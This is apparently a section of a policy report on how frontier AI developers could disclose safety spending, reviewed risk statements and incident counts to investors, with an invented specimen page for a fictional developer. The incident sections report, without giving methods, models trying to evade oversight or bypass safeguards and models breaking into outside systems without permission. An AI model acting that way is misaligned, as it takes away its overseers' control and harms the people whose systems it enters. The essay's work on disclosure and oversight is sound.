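ASU 2024-03 sorts costs by type, but US accounts also contain a few totals sorted by purpose. Companies already publish their spending on research and on advertising, and the new rule adds selling expenses. FASB did not define selling expenses, so each company decides what the term covers and publishes its definition every year. A rule on safety spending could work the same way, and FASB could write it without first defining safety. However, two developers might define safety very differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. Fixed categories would require more debate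 at FASB but would give investors a better figure.

Other parts of the rule would suit safety spending without changes. Companies may use reasonable estimates, so they would not have to trace every hour of chip use. A company that changes a definition must explain why and restate earlier years where it can. If a company shares research costs with a partner, it must disclose the reimbursements. This would reveal part of any work it had moved to a joint venture, but not the partner's own spending.

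Selling a whole division would be harder to spot. According to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, a company that treats a sold business as a discontinued operation must also remove it from earlier years' breakdowns. A developer that sold a research division on those terms would show no drop in spending, because the division's costs would be excluded from every year shown.

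The rule covers listed companies of every size, as KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025) notes, but not private ones. Anthropic will first have to apply it to its 2027 accounts, which it will publish in early 2028. It can publish a safety figure before then, because the rule lets companies add voluntary figures if they keep them separate from the required ones.

Segment reporting is the other existing rule. A segment is a part of a business whose results the company's top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, reviews separately. According to PwC's summary of a 2023 change, a company must disclose a segment's expense if it is significant, counts towards the segment's reported profit, and is regularly given to the decision-maker or easily worked out from other figures they regularly receive. BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* adds that the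 rule applies even to companies with one segment, and a specialist AI developer might have only one.

So a developer might have to publish its safety spending only if its chief executive gets a monthly sheet showing the figure. A developer that wanted to avoid disclosure could take the figure off the sheet. Stout describes companies that disclose no separate expenses and explain that their decision-maker sees only budgets or company-wide totals. Under the restatement rule that IAS Plus describes, the figure would presumably disappear from the earlier years too. This is a poor basis for safety reporting because it puts the burden on the managers who pay most attention.

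The last option is to publish a voluntary figure outside the accounts, in management's discussion of results. A company can start doing this at any time, without an audit. If the figure counts as an adjusted financial measure, SEC rules require the company to reconcile it to the nearest figure in the accounts and don't allow it in the notes. The company can also stop publishing the figure in a year when the number looks bad.

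### What an auditor could and could not verify

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification from evaluation, both of which people often call auditing. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Evaluation means judging a system or company, for instance whether its safeguards are good enough. An accounting firm could verify most of a spending note but evaluate almost none of it.

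The auditor could check salaries against payroll records, and computing costs against suppliers' invoices and logs of which job ran on which chip. It could also check that the categories add up to the research expense in the income statement, and that the company applied this year's definitions to last year's figures.

Spending on computing power is hard to divide by purpose. Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that the company moves among research, model development, customers and its own staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the phrase and uses Anthropic's accounts to put limits on the split. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. In the later period, everything else, from training runs to free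 users, made up at least 73%, and safety research could be any part of that.

A log can show that a job ran for 10,000 hours, but the team that ran the job decides whether to label it "safety". An auditor could sample the jobs and ask a specialist to read the code and results. That should catch a marketing project labelled as safety, but it would not settle how to classify dual-purpose training.

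### A risk statement with an outside reviewer

A reviewed risk statement would need an evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such evaluations. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second level, which gives reviewers more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let a reviewer rule out serious deception by the company. A statement reviewed today could therefore give investors a useful second opinion, but not proof that the developer had told the reviewer everything.

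The reviewer also needs a standard to measure against. Illinois will have auditors check whether developers follow their own rules, which gives developers a reason to write weak ones. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and to have independent reviewers check compliance. A reviewer could then find a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it.

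An annual statement would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops holding. If a company files its annual report two or three months after the year ends, the opinion might lapse before anyone reads it, and a short amendment saying so would itself be news.

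### An incident item with a fixed list

An incident item would work best with a list of events that a developer must report whether or not they matter to its share price, as US mine owners must. A draft bill in Congress contains such a list. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, it would require reports when a model tries to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operators' control. It also covers unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

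The bill would give officials early warning, so investors would benefit only if the same events also went into current reports. Its wording would need to be narrower for that purpose, because developers deliberately provoke models into evading oversight during tests, sometimes thousands of times, and reporting every attempt would make the important ones hard to find. A workable item might cover only events that reached a system outside the test or affected someone who had not agreed to take part. That would include the four break-ins by Anthropic's models but exclude misbehavior inside a sealed simulation.

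The deadline should run from when the developer discovers the event, as in the state AI laws, and the developer should explain in each report how it found the event.

### Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement

Chakravorti notes that the prospectus grew out of the railway manias as a way to tell investors about the risks they faced. He thinks AI calls for a second document covering the risks to everyone else. He would start with Anthropic because of its reporting duty under Delaware law.

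He keeps a register of AI risks with Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, which has 103 entries so far. The register ranks harms by severity, records who bore them, and tracks how ready the remedies are. He suggests comparing it with the prospectus and adding any risks the prospectus omits to the new statement. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills faded through overreliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content.

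His most concrete request concerns human oversight. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in its prospectus and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement would have to identify who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An outsider could test some of that by interviewing customers.

The register suits harms that have already happened to identifiable people, so it is a weaker guide to catastrophes such as a loss of control over AI, which would have no entry until it was too late. The examples also come from many organisations' systems, and it is unclear how responsible a general-purpose developer should be for a fraud algorithm that someone else built. A Public Risk Statement would need a rule on which harms count as the developer's own, and a section on harms that have not happened yet.

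It would also need an enforcer. Allmendinger and colleagues point to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

### A specimen page

Calloway AI is an invented developer that trains frontier models. Its page combines the spending note, the reviewed risk statement and a yearly count of incidents. Figures for 2027 are in brackets.

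| Year to 31 December 2028 | Spending, $ million | Computing power, million chip-hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only research | 310 (280) | 60 (51) | 240 (225) |
| Testing and safeguards | 540 (390) | 150 (85) | 310 (220) |
| Dual-purpose training | 1,900 (1,150) | 780 (442) | 420 (260) |
| All other research | 9,450 (6,310) | 2,910 (1,632) | 3,230 (2,195) |
| Total | 12,200 (8,130) | 3,900 (2,210) | 4,200 (2,900) |

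> *Definitions.* Safety-only research covers projects that the company did not expect to make its models more capable or easier to sell. Dual-purpose training makes models both safer and more useful. A chip-hour is one hour on a reference chip. *Reconciliation.* The spending total exceeds the research expense in the income statement by $200 million ($130 million), because the company records spending on customer-traffic filters under cost of revenue. Serving customers used a further 2,100 million (1,190 million) chip-hours.

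| Tests and incidents | 2028 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that the company's framework required | 62 | 48 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 53 | 45 |
| Passed after changes to the model or safeguards | 7 | 3 |
| Failed | 2 | 0 |
| Tests that outside bodies designed | 14 | 6 |
| Of these, not passed at the first attempt | 5 | 1 |
| Models entered outside systems without permission | 3 | 1 |
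| Safeguards off on a live platform for more than a day | 1 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | 0 | 0 |
| Share of test transcripts that the company searched | 90% | 40% |

> One model failed two tests. The company has not released it but uses it for internal research. Management rates the residual risk as "low", meaning a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that the company's models will contribute in 2029 to an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Last year's grade was "very low", meaning below 0.01%. The estimate depends most on the claim that the models cannot carry out a harmful plan without leaving traces in their logs. Pellworth Assurance, which received $3 million to review the assessment, read the unredacted evidence and interviewed staff, but did not inspect the training data. It agrees that the risk has risen, but considers the upper limit of 0.1%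 unsupported and would set it at 0.5%. Its opinion lapses if the company starts using a more capable model or changes its monitoring. The company moved training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests from safety-only research to dual-purpose training. Under the old definition, the 2027 figures were $420 million and $1,010 million. In May the company also reworded its threshold for help with biological weapons. One more model would have crossed the old threshold.

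Calloway spent about 22% of its total on the three safety categories in both years, but safety-only research fell from 3.4% of the total to 2.5%, and an increase in dual-purpose training's share offset the drop. As a share of all the company's computing power, including what it used for customers, safety-only research fell from 1.5% to 1.0%.

The note on definitions matters just as much. A reader comparing the 2028 report with the previous year's would see spending on safety-only research fall from $420 million to $310 million and might accuse the company of a cut, but on the restated figures it rose by 11%. A company could also change its definitions to make a cut look like an increase, so the report has to include the old figures.

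The incident lines need similar care. Reported break-ins tripled from one to three, but the company also searched more than twice as much of its test record. If break-ins were as frequent in the unsearched part of the record as in the searched part, the totals would be about 2.5 and 3.3, an increase of a third. With counts this small, the increase could easily be due to chance.

The outside tests are probably the most revealing entry. On the first attempt, Calloway's models failed 5 of the 14 tests that outsiders designed and only 4 of the 48 that the company designed. Either the outsiders chose harder subjects or the company knows what its own tests look for.

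An accounting firm could sign off on the first table and the restatement. It could count the tests and check the results against records, but it couldn't judge whether the tests were good. Everything under "residual risk" would depend on Calloway's and Pellworth's judgement.

### Comparing the designs

The table gives a judgement on each design and, in brackets, the case that supports it.

| Design | Definition | Checking | Comparability | Gaming | Legal exposure | Use to investors |
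|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller risk factors | Loose (cyber guidance) | Very little (audits leave out the narrative) | Poor (interchangeable AI passages) | Easy, through boilerplate (cyber guidance) | Low, unless a "possible" event has already happened (Alphabet) | Some, when specific (Anthropic's threshold warning) |
| Spending note | Workable if a rule fixes the categories (OpenAI's pledge) | Good for totals, weak for purpose (Chinese research spending) | Fair with shared categories (emissions scopes) | Moderate, worse if a reward depends on a threshold (China's tax break) | Low, because it reports past facts (California's emissions ruling) | Moderate, showing priorities but not danger (Superalignment) |
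| Reviewed risk statement | Hard, with no agreed unit (unlike emissions) | Expert opinion only, with no backtest (unlike banks) | Poor unless developers estimate the same event (German loans) | Serious if the estimate limits the company (banks short of capital) | High (*Omnicare*) | Potentially the highest (METR's reviews) |
| Incident item | Good with a fixed list (mine safety) | Fair, depending on the search (Anthropic's transcripts) | Fair if reports state the search effort (Anthropic's transcripts) | Moderate, through delay (cyber rule) | Moderate (Unisys) | High when the news is fresh (mine safety) |
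| Public Risk Statement | Very broad (EU double materiality) | Weak without an enforcer (Delaware reports) | Poor (ESG ratings) | Easy, by filling in the soft categories (TCFD) | Uncertain (California's SB 261) | Low for holders of one company, higher for index funds (no direct case) |

The spending note and the incident item are the easiest to check, but they report things that have already happened and don't show investors how dangerous the models are. The reviewed risk statement is meant to show that, but it scores worst on almost every other criterion. The designs can still support one another. If Calloway had published its "very low" grade for 2027 and then filed three reports of break-ins during 2028, investors would have had a reason to doubt the grade months before management changed it.

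### Large spending may signal danger or waste

A bigger safety budget may reflect more care, more dangerous models or waste, so critics can fairly say that investors will read whatever they like into the figure. Investors already do this with general research spending, which companies have published for decades without claiming that more is always better.

A falling figure can be just as misleading. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without extra safety work. Keeping safety at a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the chance to 57.7%. A schedule that leaves customers equally well off, but starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then cuts back, lowers it to 51.0%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later.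 These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't estimate the real danger, but the point about timing is plausible. Under the better schedule, an investor would see the safety share drop year after year and might mistake this for neglect.

Publishing spending alongside test results, incidents and a risk statement removes some of the ambiguity. If a developer's safety share falls while its models fail more tests, timing is a less convincing explanation for the fall. It would also help if management briefly explained why the figure changed, since investors could compare the explanation with what happened the following year. The objection is still a strong argument against any rule that sets a minimum share, because such a rule treats more spending as better in every case.

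### Candour invites lawsuits

The State of AI, in a commentary on Anthropic's share sale, describes a risk with either approach to disclosure. If the company writes about the danger the way its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers can use the filing as an admission that its product may be catastrophic. If it plays the danger down, the filing will contradict what one of its senior safety researchers has already said in public. According to the commentary, the second risk may be worse.

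Besides shareholders, a developer would have to consider people harmed by its model. They could use a published risk estimate to argue that the developer foresaw the harm, which is often the deciding issue in a negligence case. A developer that puts the chance of an event at 0.1% has in effect said that it foresaw the event.

Keeping quiet offers less protection than it seems to, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents during a lawsuit, and an estimate that managers discussed but left out of the annual report would look worse than a published one. Brundage and colleagues add that an independent audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care. This would help an honest developer that had a bad accident, though an audit with poor results might hurt a developer's defense.

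Congress could also limit how plaintiffs use the disclosure in court. In 1998, to encourage companies to share what they knew about the year-2000 computer bug, it barred plaintiffs in most civil suits from using a company's public statements about the bug as proof that those statements were true. The protection did not cover securities suits over SEC filings. A similar law for AI would encourage more candid estimates but make it harder for victims to win compensation. A narrower version could protect only the probability estimate and leave the facts behind it open to challenge.

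The spending note carries much less of this risk, because Calloway's $310 million figure is either true or false on the day it is published, and a true figure gives a shareholder little to sue over.

### Details may help attackers or rivals

Attackers could learn from details of how a safeguard failed, and they could use a list of failed tests to choose which model to try. These are good reasons to keep methods out of a public filing, but weaker reasons to keep out numbers. The specimen says that a Calloway model failed two tests but doesn't describe them, and nobody outside the company can use that model.

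Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full audit report to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator, and a redacted or shortened version to the public. They point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality agreements.

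Redaction can hide the most alarming passage in a report, because that passage often has the strongest case for being kept secret. The reviewer should therefore be free to say whether the redactions affected its conclusions, as METR could in its later review of Anthropic.

Rivals might learn something from the computing figures, such as how quickly Calloway's research is growing. But Gan has already worked out limits on Anthropic's allocation from its published accounts, and a competitor would gain little from knowing that safety-only research used 1% of Calloway's chips. If companies worry about revealing the totals, they could publish percentages and show the amounts only to the auditor. A short delay in disclosure would protect against attackers while a developer fixes a flaw, much as the cyber rule allows delays on national security grounds.

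### Shareholders may want different things

The hardest objection is that investors don't all want the same thing. In the earlier example, a $20 billion precaution halves a $1.5 trillion developer's 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster. Suppose that a fifth of the damage, $10 trillion, would fall on other listed companies, and that one fund owns 1% of the developer and nothing else while another owns 1% of every listed company.

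| | Fund that owns only the developer | Fund that owns the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost | $200 million | $200 million |
| Gain from a safer developer | $75 million | $75 million |
| Gain from safer other holdings | None | $500 million |
| Result | Loses $125 million | Gains $375 million |

The first fund might use a note on safety spending to demand cuts, so disclosure could reduce that spending. The second would use the figures to press for more, unless it decided that slower AI would cost its other holdings more than the disaster might.

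The SEC could respond that it protects investors as owners of the company whose report they are reading, and that the second fund's wider interests are a matter for Congress. But the materiality test does not define the reasonable shareholder as someone who owns shares in only one company. Large index funds are among the biggest shareholders in most listed companies, so it would be odd to treat their concerns as unreasonable.

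Disclosure also doesn't need to settle which fund is right. Managers can read both sets of demands, and at Anthropic the founders and the trust can outvote either fund. A public benefit corporation has another reason to publish, because its directors must weigh other people's interests as well as shareholders'. For an ordinary company, the case for including harm to outsiders rests on the public interest, and Congress could say so openly, as it did for mines. Chakravorti offers shareholders a more selfish reason to include it, since they may one day have to pay for harm to others.
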